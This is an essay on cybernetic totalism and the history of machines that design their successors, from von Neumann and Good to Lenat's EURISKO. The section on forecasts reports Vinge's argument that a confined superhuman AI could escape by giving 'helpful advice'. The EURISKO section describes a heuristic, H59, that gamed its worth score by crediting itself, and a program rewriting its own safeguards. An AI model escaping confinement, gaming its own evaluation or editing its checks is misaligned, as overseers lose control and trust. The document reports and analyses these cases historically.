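# Cybernetic totalism and the claim that computers will design their own successors

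## What the claim says

Cybernetic totalism is the belief that information processing explains people, culture and reality completely, and better than anything else does. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who pioneered virtual reality, introduced the name in 2000 for a set of beliefs that he met among his friends and colleagues but did not share.

Cybernetic totalism includes a prediction that machines will build better machines. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) described computers "smart enough to design their own successors", whose generations would follow one another in "ever swifter passages" until they reached "God-like omniscience". He rejected the prediction, arguing that someone must first write the software that starts the process.

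### Four steps

A generation, in this setting, is one step in which a system produces a more capable successor. Lanier's sentence then contains four separate predictions, and each could fail even if the ones before it came true:

1. Starting software exists: somebody obtains a first program able to design a better program than itself.
2. The successor it designs is better at design too, and so can repeat the step.
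3. Each generation arrives sooner than the last.
4. The sequence continues to something like omniscience.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) pointed out that the process could start with a system far below human level, provided it could improve itself or design something better. He added that the clearest case in practice is still people building a machine more intelligent than themselves. Besides direct programming, Chalmers listed machine learning, artificial evolution and copying a brain neuron by neuron as ways to create such a machine, and he doubted that direct programming would be the method that succeeded.

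A program might produce a faster version of itself that is no better at finding the next improvement, and the sequence of successors would end there. Chalmers called the assumption that rules this out the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thought it the most crucial assumption in the argument. The argument does not depend on settling what intelligence is, because he could restate it in terms of programming ability. If better programmers can always make programmers that are better still, programming ability will explode. Chalmers left open whether the ability to do science, or to be wise, would rise along with it.

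Each generation might come faster than the last because the hardware improves. A computer that runs twice as fast finishes the same design work in half the time. Another possible reason is that each generation is more skilled at design. In *One Half of an Argument*, a reply to Lanier, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) held that evolution and technology accelerate because "each stage introduces more powerful methods for creating the next stage". Either reason could hold without the other, and both could be offset if the problems get harder as the easy improvements run out.

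Lanier's word "omniscience" is stronger than what Kurzweil, one of his main targets, claimed. Kurzweil wrote that evolution moves towards the qualities people ascribe to God but "never reaches infinite levels". Chalmers argued for superintelligence, which he defined as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A machine could reach that level and still lack a great deal of knowledge. So somebody could accept the first three steps, expect machines far more capable than people, and reject the fourth step as Lanier worded it.

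### The six beliefs, and who holds them

Lanier gave what he called a partial roster of the beliefs that make up cybernetic totalism. In short form:

1. Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience does not exist, or does not matter.
4. Something like Darwin's theory is the best account of all creativity and culture.
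5. Moore's law will improve the quality of information systems as well as their quantity.
6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and computers will soon overwhelm people.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Lanier used the term loosely to mean that computing gets about twice as fast for a given cost every year and a half.

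He held that a person must accept the first five beliefs before accepting the sixth, which he called an eschatology, a doctrine of the end of the world. The four steps depend on much less. They do not require denying subjective experience. Chalmers measured intelligence wholly by behaviour for the purposes of his argument, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. Nor do the steps require believing that information is the key to reality, because one program can improve another whatever the world is ultimately made of.

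The claim depends on only a weak form of the belief about people. It requires that some machine be able to do the work of human designers, but not that people be "no more than" patterns, or even that the brain be a conventional computer. As Chalmers observed, the critics Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that the brain follows rules or algorithms in the ordinary way, but their arguments left room for a mechanical brain whose workings people might reproduce by other means.

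Darwin's theory relates to the start of the sequence. Lanier thought his colleagues relied on evolution to explain how computers could become creative without anyone knowing how to program creativity. Evolution is one way to get the starting software, and believing in it is necessary only if every other way fails. Moore's law relates to the third step. Faster hardware could shorten each generation, and Chalmers relied on it when he argued that the later steps would follow quickly, but better designers could shorten them without it.

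The sixth belief depends on the claim, not the reverse. Self-designing computers are supposed to cause the upheaval it describes, and none of the four steps requires biology or physics to merge with anything. A person could therefore reject cybernetic totalism as a philosophy and still expect computers to design their successors. Lanier allowed for this by asking readers to judge his point that real computers behave differently from the ideal computers of theory separately from his views on the first five beliefs.

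The label comes from a critic, Lanier, who wrote that the beliefs had no generally accepted name and that he "sometimes" called them cybernetic totalism. He took "cybernetic" from the mathematician Norbert Wiener's work on feedback, the principle by which a thermostat governs a heating system, but he distinguished that work from the dogma he was criticizing. The American Prospect explained in 2001 that "totalism" refers to an intellectual synthesis that offers an explanation for almost everything. Kurzweil rejected the label, writing of cybernetic totalists "such as myself (not that I accept this characterization)", and complained that Lanier had misdescribed his views. He agreed with Lanier about subjective experience, calling consciousness the most important ontological question. He also corrected the timetable, predicting hardware able to emulate a brain for $1,000 by 2020, the software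 around 2030, and the singularity perhaps in 2040 or 2050.

Lanier did not suppose that his opponents all thought alike. He openly wondered whether the biologist Richard Dawkins and the philosopher Daniel Dennett would accept the sixth belief, though he regarded their ideas as its foundation. His list of beliefs is best read as a position he assembled from several people, none of whom necessarily held all of it.

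### Recursive self-improvement, intelligence explosion, singularity

Both believers and critics use three terms for what the four steps describe, and they often use one where another would be clearer. In *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, an intelligence explosion is the process it drives, and a singularity is the supposed end state.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each improved system helps to make the next improvement, including improvements in the ability to improve. The last part of the definition comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who set out the idea in 2001 as "seed AI", his name for the software that starts the process. A chess program that gets stronger by playing against itself does not qualify unless the practice also makes it better at learning.

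The word "self" is used loosely here. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes both an AI that edits its own files and an AI that builds an entirely new system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also includes a research arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure, as long as each cycle's gains add to the capacity for the next.

A more serious disagreement is about how much of the work people can still do if the process is to count as recursive self-improvement. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) requires only that AI helps with research on AI, and that the improved systems then help more. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". Scientific American,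 reporting on the same post, wrote of systems that build their successors "with little human input", which is a weaker requirement. Whether recursive self-improvement has already begun depends on which definition is used. Lanier describes computers that do the designing themselves, which is closest to Anthropic's definition.

An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in machine ability caused by recursive self-improvement. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a working definition in which each AI develops a more advanced one "faster and better than the last time". Under this definition, machines that improve their successors by a little less each time, or take longer over each one, are improving recursively but not causing an intelligence explosion. Chalmers also distinguished a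 "speed explosion", in which machines think faster and faster but no better.

"Singularity" is the least settled of the three terms. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, used it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and "our models must be discarded". Kurzweil used it for the time when nonbiological intelligence dominates biological intelligence. Chalmers distinguished a loose sense (ever faster change with unpredictable results), a strict sense (speed and intelligence going to infinity) and a moderate sense, which he adopted and which is the same as Good's intelligence explosion. In a later reply to commentators, he used "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" interchangeably. That is convenient in a philosophical argument, but it hides a difference from Vinge's usage. Vinge thought that close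 links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the human brain, might bring about the singularity without any computer having to design its successor.

### Faster generations with smaller gains

"Ever swifter" does not imply "ever more able". Suppose that the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, never exceeds four years. In this idealised case, endlessly many generations fit into that time, whether or not each is more able than the last.

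Now suppose the first successor is 50% more able than the starting system, the second is 25% more able than the first, and the gain keeps halving with each new system.

| Generation | Time it takes (years) | Time elapsed (years) | Gain | Ability (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 25% | 1.88 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 12.5% | 2.11 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 6.25% | 2.24 |
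| 5 | 0.125 | 3.875 | 3.125% | 2.31 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 3.996 | 0.1% | 2.38 |

By the tenth generation, a new machine arrives in about a day and a half, but it is hardly better than the one it replaces. Total ability, as a multiple of its starting level, is 1.5 × 1.25 × 1.125 and so on, which never exceeds about 2.4. There must be a ceiling because 1 + g is at most e^g for any gain g, so the product of all the factors is at most e raised to the sum of the gains. That sum is 1, so ability can never exceed e, or about 2.718, times its starting level.

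In Chalmers's explosive case, each machine is twice as fast as its maker and 10% more intelligent, and the gain never shrinks. A hundred generations then multiply intelligence by almost 14,000, still within the four years. Chalmers also described how the proportionality thesis might fail. A 10% increase might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21% above where it began, even if the timetable were the same.

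However, ability can grow without limit even if each generation's gain is smaller than the last. If the gains run ½, ⅓, ¼, ⅕ and so on, ability after n generations is (n + 2)/2 times its starting level. Ability has a ceiling only if the gains shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite.

The timetable is an idealisation too. On the halving schedule, the twentieth generation would take about two minutes, and Chalmers noted that the laws of physics, as currently accepted, would stop such a sequence from continuing indefinitely. But a limit on how quickly generations can follow one another does not by itself limit ability. If each generation takes two years and improves ability by 10%, ability grows about 117-fold in a century and keeps growing for as long as the gains hold.

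## The vision of machines that design machines, 1948–2000

Scientists had been describing machines that make other machines for half a century before Lanier asked who would write the starting software. Alan Turing and I. J. Good both proposed training the first capable program instead of writing it in full. Later forecasters also suggested methods, but they based their predicted dates mainly on the falling cost of hardware.

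### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

In lectures in 1948 and 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann considered whether a machine could build another more complicated than itself. Machine tools are more complicated than the parts they make, and this seems necessary, because a machine that builds another needs a full description of the other machine plus rules for assembling it. By that reasoning, each generation should be simpler than the one before, but simple organisms have had far more complicated descendants.

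Von Neumann wanted a machine that could reproduce and also do other useful work. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, he took his inspiration from Turing's universal computing machine, a single machine that can imitate any other once it has a description of it. Von Neumann's automaton would do the same for construction. He imagined it floating among an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple part, such as girders, switches, artificial muscles and devices for joining and cutting. It had four components:

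- a constructor, which builds any machine whose description it receives and uses up the description as it works;
- a copier, which turns one description into two;
- a controller, which starts the other two at the right moments;
- a description of the constructor, copier and controller, in the form of a long chain of parts.

The controller first starts the copier, which duplicates the description. It then starts the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller from one of the two descriptions. Finally, it attaches the other description to the new machine and separates both from the original machine. The new machine can then reproduce in the same way.

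None of the components can reproduce alone. The constructor and copier work on any description, so von Neumann could define them before giving them a description of themselves, and the scheme is therefore not circular. He used a description because a machine's parts connect in every direction, which makes the machine hard to copy directly. The description is a chain that the copier can follow link by link.

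If the description also covers another device, D, the automaton builds a copy of itself with D attached, which has more parts than its builder. Von Neumann concluded that construction is degenerative below a "critical size" and can become "explosive" above it, with each automaton producing others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself" (quoted in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*). He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of parts, but he had no good estimate.

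Von Neumann showed how a machine could make a successor more complicated than itself, but not how it could work out which successor would be better. The automaton builds D from a description that somebody else has to supply, and von Neumann accepted that the description of a machine is as complex as the machine. New plans in his scheme came only from evolution by mutation, through random changes to the description. A change to the constructor, copier or controller would usually leave the offspring sterile, but a change to D would pass to later generations.

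He left open whether automata could progress from less efficient types to more efficient ones, and said that any answer needed a clearer definition of "efficiency". He also defined complication only informally, as "the potentiality to do things". Zhang and colleagues suggest that the length of the shortest possible description might serve as a proxy for it, though they do not assume that this gives a single scale of complexity for today's language models.

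### Turing's child machine

Von Neumann designed the first machine himself. In a paper on whether machines can think, Turing (1950) considered how people might get a program too large for them to write.

Alan Turing's imitation game tests whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation. Turing guessed that satisfactory play would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage, and he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", but he wanted a faster method.

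Turing's alternative was to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He did not expect the first child program to be good. An experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, change it and try again, in a process much like evolution. But the experimenter could be faster than evolution by tracing the cause of a weakness and choosing a change likely to fix it.

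The education would use rewards and punishments. A punishment would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward would make it more likely to. Turing saw that this method alone would be very slow, because the amount of information the pupil received could not exceed their number. He therefore wanted to use rewards and punishments to teach the machine to obey orders in a symbolic language, and to do the rest of the teaching in that language. He had tried a simple child machine himself and taught it a few things, but did not consider the experiment really successful.

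Under Turing's proposal, people can obtain the finished program without understanding it. He expected that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the machine. People still have to write a program that learns well. Turing called it "our hope" that such a program would be short, but he had no evidence for this.

In two passages, Turing came close to predicting that the educated machine would design a successor. He suggested that the machine might work out for itself some of the rules that guide its reasoning, such as not using a slow method after finding a quicker one. He also compared minds to atomic piles. In a small pile, the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away, but in a pile above a critical size, it keeps growing. He thought most human minds produce, on average, less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a few produce whole theories.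 He asked whether a machine could be "supercritical" too. He offered the comparison as a recitation "tending to produce belief", not as a convincing argument.

Turing thought the problem was "mainly one of programming". He argued that machines probably did not need to run any faster, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

### Good's argument

Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, was the first of these writers to describe machines that design better machines. In a lecture, Good (1959) said that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it could start work on a better one, and "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He said the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, so the important thing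 was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

He also thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a critical size, so the world would go quickly from having no very good machine to having many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

The well-known version of the argument comes from Good (1964), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which appeared in print in 1965. It has five steps:

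1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough.

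The third step is plausible, because people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and a much better designer should be able to improve on their work. However, the definition compares the machine with one person at a time, while the design would presumably have taken a large team years. Running several copies of the machine might close this small gap.

The fourth step needs more support than Good gave it. For an explosion, the first better machine's successors must keep finding improvements that are large enough and quick enough. Chalmers's proportionality thesis addresses this requirement. Good did not argue for anything like it, and attempts to test it came decades later.

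Good did try to show that the explosion could start from a human-level machine. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could make it ultraintelligent at double the cost. He gave no reason for the figure. If doubling a machine's size improved its thinking only a little, its builders would pay twice as much and still not have a machine that could start the explosion.

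The condition about docility applies only to the last step, so an explosion could happen whether or not the first machine was docile. Good wrote that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which means people would depend on the machine itself for the method of controlling it. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at 100,000 million pounds, and Good suggested that such a machine would be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain", because it might harm humanity rather than benefit it. Yet he began the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

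Good relied on learning for the starting software. Good (1962) had already suggested that programming techniques might not be enough, and that builders might need networks resembling the brain, with connections that were at least partly random. In the 1964 paper, he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network, which a teacher would instruct much as one instructs a child. He also proposed a learning rule in which each artificial synapse, or connection between neurons, has a strength that changes in steps. The strength has a small chance of going up a step when the network uses the connection successfully, and a small chance of going down a step when the connection lies idle for long enough. He thought the chances had to be small, or the strengths would change too fast for the machine to be useful.

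This method was a long way from a working program. In 1959, Good had reviewed the perceptron, an early trainable network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The perceptron seemed able to tell whether a shape was in the left or right half of its field of view, and "there was a rumour" that it could distinguish squares from circles. In the later paper, Good admitted that he had no blueprint and wrote that the machine would not reach the drawing board "until many people have talked big, and others have built small".

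I. J. Good's predicted dates were wrong. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means between 1972 and 1989. In 1964 he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff wrote equations for the kind of explosion that Good had argued would happen. In *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, Grace Solomonoff (2026) places him at the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where artificial intelligence got its name, and credits him with inventing algorithmic probability, a mathematical theory of prediction, in 1960.

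In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) forecast a series of milestones that began with a general theory of problem solving. Next he expected a machine that could usefully work on improving itself and one that could read almost any English text. Machines with roughly human ability in particular fields would follow, and later there would be enough of them to equal all the world's computer scientists.

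The starting software was to come from the general theory, which Solomonoff called the most critical bottleneck. The theory had to cover learning and the invention of new concepts. He thought it might take between 1 and 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. He complained that too few people were working on it because commercial success was drawing students into industry. He reported that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early AI program, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat had not yet succeeded with his program EURISKO either, though he was optimistic.

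The equations describe what happens after machines can do the work of computer scientists. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with its size at the start as the unit. Let x be the amount of computing that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let R be the yearly spending on machine researchers. Then

dc/dt = Rx

so the community grows by the amount of computing that the money buys. Solomonoff also assumed that the proportional rate at which computing gets cheaper depends on the number of researchers:

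d(ln x)/dt = Ac

He set A at 0.1733, so that with the original community (c = 1) the amount of computing per dollar would double every four years, the rate he took for 1985. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/2R. Putting this back into the first equation leaves a single equation for the community:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, its growth rate depends on its square, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before and c reaches infinity in a finite time. Exponential growth, in which the rate is proportional to size, stays finite at every date. Solomonoff found that c reaches infinity after 4.62 years if R is 1, after 11.11 years if R is 0.1 and after 21.51 years if R is 0.01. A hundredfold cut in spending multiplies the time to infinity by less than five.

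He took R = 0.1 as his main case. A machine with the computing power of a human brain cost perhaps $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 of them, enough to match the computer science community, would cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the infinity point in about 2036.

Solving the equations for this case shows how late most of the growth comes. (The exact times are about a tenth of a year shorter than the ones Solomonoff printed.)

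| Size of community (c) | Years after the start | Computing per dollar (x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 87 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 8,700 |
| Infinite | 11.0 | Infinite |

Solomonoff did not believe that growth would become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have broken down, and claimed only that a growth factor of at least 100 in those 11 years was "very likely". But even that factor depends on the equations holding almost up to the point where he expected them to fail, because in them the community reaches 100 times its original size only about six weeks before the infinity point. For the community to grow from 10 times its original size to 100 times, computing has to become a hundred times cheaper in roughly a year, a drop that took about 27 years at the 1985 rate. If computing kept getting cheaper only at that rate, the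 same spending would give a community 4.3 times its original size after 11 years.

The model also has no term for software. It converts computing power into researchers at a fixed rate, and so assumes that software is no longer a bottleneck when the model's timeline begins. In an afterthought, Solomonoff said that his hardware costs might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10. He thought that another effect might offset this error. The parts of one large machine can share all their information, so it should do far more science than the same computing power divided among separate minds.

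### Forecasts from Drexler to Kurzweil

By the early 1980s people were telling the story without explaining how the software would work. In *Jaron Lanier on Staying Human*, an excerpt from his 2010 book, Lanier recalled the version the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky used to tell over dinner. Twenty or thirty years into the new century, robots would build copies of themselves that were a little better than the originals "because of intelligent software". Those copies would build the next generation in less time, and so on until superintelligent robots suddenly ruled the Earth. This is a critic's memory of a dinner-table story, so a technical plan shouldn't be expected. The story includes the first three of the four steps in the claim, with the starting software taken as given.

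The main books and papers of the following years differed more than their shared optimism suggests.

| Author | Where the first capable system comes from | Date | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler (1986) | Automated engineering programs, or a copy of the brain's structure in faster parts | The "near future", in Vinge's summary | Superhuman machines that people keep confined |
| Moravec (1988, 1998) | Robots that people improve in stages | Brain-equivalent hardware between 2010 and 2030; humanlike robots about 2040 | Robots as humanity's heirs |
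| Vinge (1993) | Computers, networks, close links between people and computers, or biology | 2005 to 2030 | A world that existing ideas cannot describe |
| Kurzweil (1999) | The brain's own methods, neural networks and simulated evolution | Brain-equivalent hardware for $1,000 about 2020; human-level machines about 2029 | People and machines merge by 2099 |

Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* was mainly about nanotechnology, the construction of objects molecule by molecule. If engineers could build at that scale, they might reproduce the structure of a brain in much faster components without first understanding how it thinks. This was a possible answer to the question about starting software, but it relied on another technology that did not exist. Drexler was more hopeful than Good about control. According to *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the text of a talk at a NASA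 symposium, Drexler thought that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge disagreed, arguing that a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did the most to put the forecast on a hardware timetable. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated the computing power of the brain and projected when machines would match it. Ten years later he put the figure at about 100 trillion instructions per second. He compared the work of the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, with that of a computer vision program, then scaled up to the whole brain. He expected cheap machines to reach this level in the 2020s, but the calculation could not predict when the software would be ready. For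 the software, he described a development programme in which robots would acquire abilities in roughly the order that animals had, from simple perception to reasoning.

Vinge said that his confidence in the first three of his four routes depended largely on hardware. Hardware had improved along "an amazingly steady curve", and largely because of that trend he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. A correspondent, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying the same thing for thirty years, so Vinge specified that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

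Vinge was also more cautious than his reputation suggests about how soon the software would follow the hardware. He thought devising it would be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation", so self-aware machines would come only after hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. Participants at a 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines disagreed even about when hardware would match the brain. Most agreed with Moravec that this was ten to forty years away. Some thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others thought single neurons might do so much computing that the machines were short by a factor of ten billion.

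The route Vinge called intelligence amplification avoids the problem of starting software. People would use better interfaces and networks until a person and a computer together counted as superhumanly intelligent. He thought this was probably much easier than AI alone, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making the human half. If a singularity happened this way, Lanier could still have been right about the software.

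Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong. Hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s because people had been unable to automate the design work that further improvement required. There would be very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". Vinge thus made progress in hardware depend on machines taking over part of their own design, whereas most of the other authors treated it as something that would continue by itself.

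Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) extended the hardware curve back to mechanical calculators and vacuum tubes to show that the trend did not depend on any one technology. For the software, he expected engineers to scan the brain, copy its ways of working, and combine them with neural networks and programs that evolve. He repeated the plan to scan and copy the brain in his 2001 reply to Lanier. But he based his dates on the hardware curve, allowing about a decade for the software to catch up.

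### Joy's warning

In April 2000, *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. His position made it hard for readers to see him as an enemy of technology. Joy had met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and later read Kurzweil's book and Moravec's.

Joy accepted much of the forecast but drew the opposite lesson from it. He had once expected Moore's law to run out in about 2010, but progress in molecular electronics persuaded him that it could continue for about another thirty years. Computers would then be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and he thought that might be enough for intelligent robots. His argument is based on hardware, and the essay proposes nothing new for the software.

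Joy was equally worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology, because their products might also copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-copying organism or machine could spread far beyond anything its makers intended. Von Neumann's abstract machine had become a practical danger. The danger did not depend on intelligence, since a copier that never improved could still do enormous damage if it multiplied without limit. He proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should give up developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

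Joy had doubts about software too. Struggling throughout his career to build reliable systems had taught him that people tend to overestimate their ability to design things, which made him fear that intelligent machines would turn out badly. Lanier, who published his manifesto later the same year, partly in answer to Joy, took the same difficulty as a reason to doubt that anyone would manage to build them.

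## Early programs meant to improve programs, 1976–2000

When Lanier wrote that nobody had shown any ability to write the starting software, programmers had been trying to write it for at least 24 years. Some wrote down rules of thumb for making discoveries and had a program revise the rules. Others imitated evolution, varying programs blindly and keeping the ones that did best on a test.

### AM's run of discoveries

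Douglas Lenat wrote AM (Automated Mathematician) for his doctorate at Stanford University, completed in 1976. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to look for examples of any new concept, and another was to make a concept more general if it had too few examples. AM had no theorem to prove and followed whichever lines of work its heuristics rated most promising.

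AM reached addition from the union of two sets, and then multiplication from addition. A heuristic about studying inverses led it to divisors, and one about extreme cases led it to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians already knew all of this, but Lenat had not put it into the program.

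After about 200 discoveries, AM began to produce concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat blamed the heuristics, which he had written for sets rather than numbers, but adding new ones by hand raised the share only slightly. AM could not write heuristics itself, so its ability to find concepts did not improve as it accumulated more of them.

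Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt the program at MIT, found another cause. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), he explains that AM got from sets to numbers through a single heuristic, which replaced every item in a list with the same token so that lists of equal length became identical. Lenat named the resulting strings of tokens "Numbers". The heuristic worked only on things with internal structure, which the strings lacked, so AM could never use it again. Haase concluded that a discovery program has to produce concepts it can feed back into its own machinery.

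### One cycle of rewriting in EURISKO

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, stored its heuristics in the same format as its concepts, as records with labelled slots. A heuristic that could modify a concept could therefore modify another heuristic, or itself. Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), described one such cycle, which started with a heuristic called H12:

1. EURISKO had used H12 many times. Another heuristic called for generalising anything with a long record of success, so the program added that task to its list.
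2. H12 had a quick test for whether it might be relevant, with several conditions joined by AND. EURISKO made a copy with OR in place of AND, so that any one condition was enough.
3. The program tried out the copy. It passed the quick test much more often than H12, but it proved useful no more often and saved no time.
4. EURISKO deleted the copy and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic. Most of these were probably too sweeping, so the program followed each of them only some of the time and kept a record of the results. It eventually kept the one about AND and OR for good, along with a variant of another.

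Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg call EURISKO one of the first recursively self-improving systems. It fits the definition because it became slightly better at changing its own heuristics, though only by avoiding one kind of mistake.

Larger gains were rare. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, EURISKO evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to mathematics. The program also edited its own code, for example by replacing a general test of equality with a faster, narrower one. A few edits made it run better, but most were useless or introduced bugs. Lenat had also made the main control loop editable, but every change EURISKO made to it introduced a bug.

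### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's most famous success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. A ship has about 50 settings, and a fleet can contain up to 100 ships, so nobody could test every combination. Lenat, who had never played the game, entered a sensible starting fleet and 146 concepts from the rulebooks. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle against the previous version and looked for design rules that would have favoured the winner. It made alterations at random at first, but soon used these rules to guide them. According to Johnson, it simulated some 10,000 battles in total.

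At the national tournament in July 1981, most entrants had about 20 large ships, each with light armour and one enormous gun. Lenat entered 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed 15 of his ships and 5 of his opponent's. By the time the opponent had none left, Lenat had more than 40. He won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules, and he won again in 1982 with a fleet mostly of fast ships with no armour. They then told him they would end the tournaments if he won a third time, so he stopped entering.

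Lenat said that EURISKO had found loopholes in the game and little of use to a real navy. Under one rule, for instance, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

Lenat did much of the work himself. Each morning he read through the night's results, removed heuristics he thought wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and thought neither could have won alone.

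The 1982 win is the best evidence that EURISKO's improvements helped it make further ones. The organisers announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament, and Lenat told Johnson that a week would not have been enough in 1981. A heuristic kept from that year, to choose a nearly extreme design but not the most extreme one, quickly led to an almost defenceless ship that played a key part in the new fleet. But this heuristic was about designing Traveller fleets, not about finding heuristics, and Lenat had also gained a year's experience.

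### The heuristic that took credit

EURISKO gave every heuristic a worth of up to 1,000, based partly on the discoveries it had led to. H59, one of the first heuristics it wrote, soon reached 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what H59 had done to earn the score. He eventually found that whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. In Johnson's slightly different account, H59 searched the existing concepts for those with the highest worth and put its name on them.

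Lenat had trouble protecting EURISKO from its own heuristics, because they could change any safeguard he wrote into the code. A system that rewrites itself needs some way to tell whether a change is an improvement, and EURISKO could rewrite that too. Lenat finally moved a small part of the program out of the heuristics' reach. Another problem was a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. That heuristic was among the first EURISKO deleted, so the more general deletion stopped.

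### Why progress stalled

Lenat had expected that heuristics could be discovered in the same way as mathematical concepts. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), he and John Seely Brown explained why this was wrong. They reported that learning new heuristics had proved much harder than anyone had realised, and attributed much of AM's success to the way it represented its concepts.

AM wrote its definitions as short programs in Lisp, a programming language with deep roots in mathematics. Its definition of a set of sets was two lines long and checked that something was a set whose members were all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" produced the definition of a list of lists, which also makes sense. Small changes to short Lisp programs often produced sensible mathematics, even though AM had no understanding of the subject. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, its definitions grew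 to half a page, and the same kinds of changes rarely produced anything useful.

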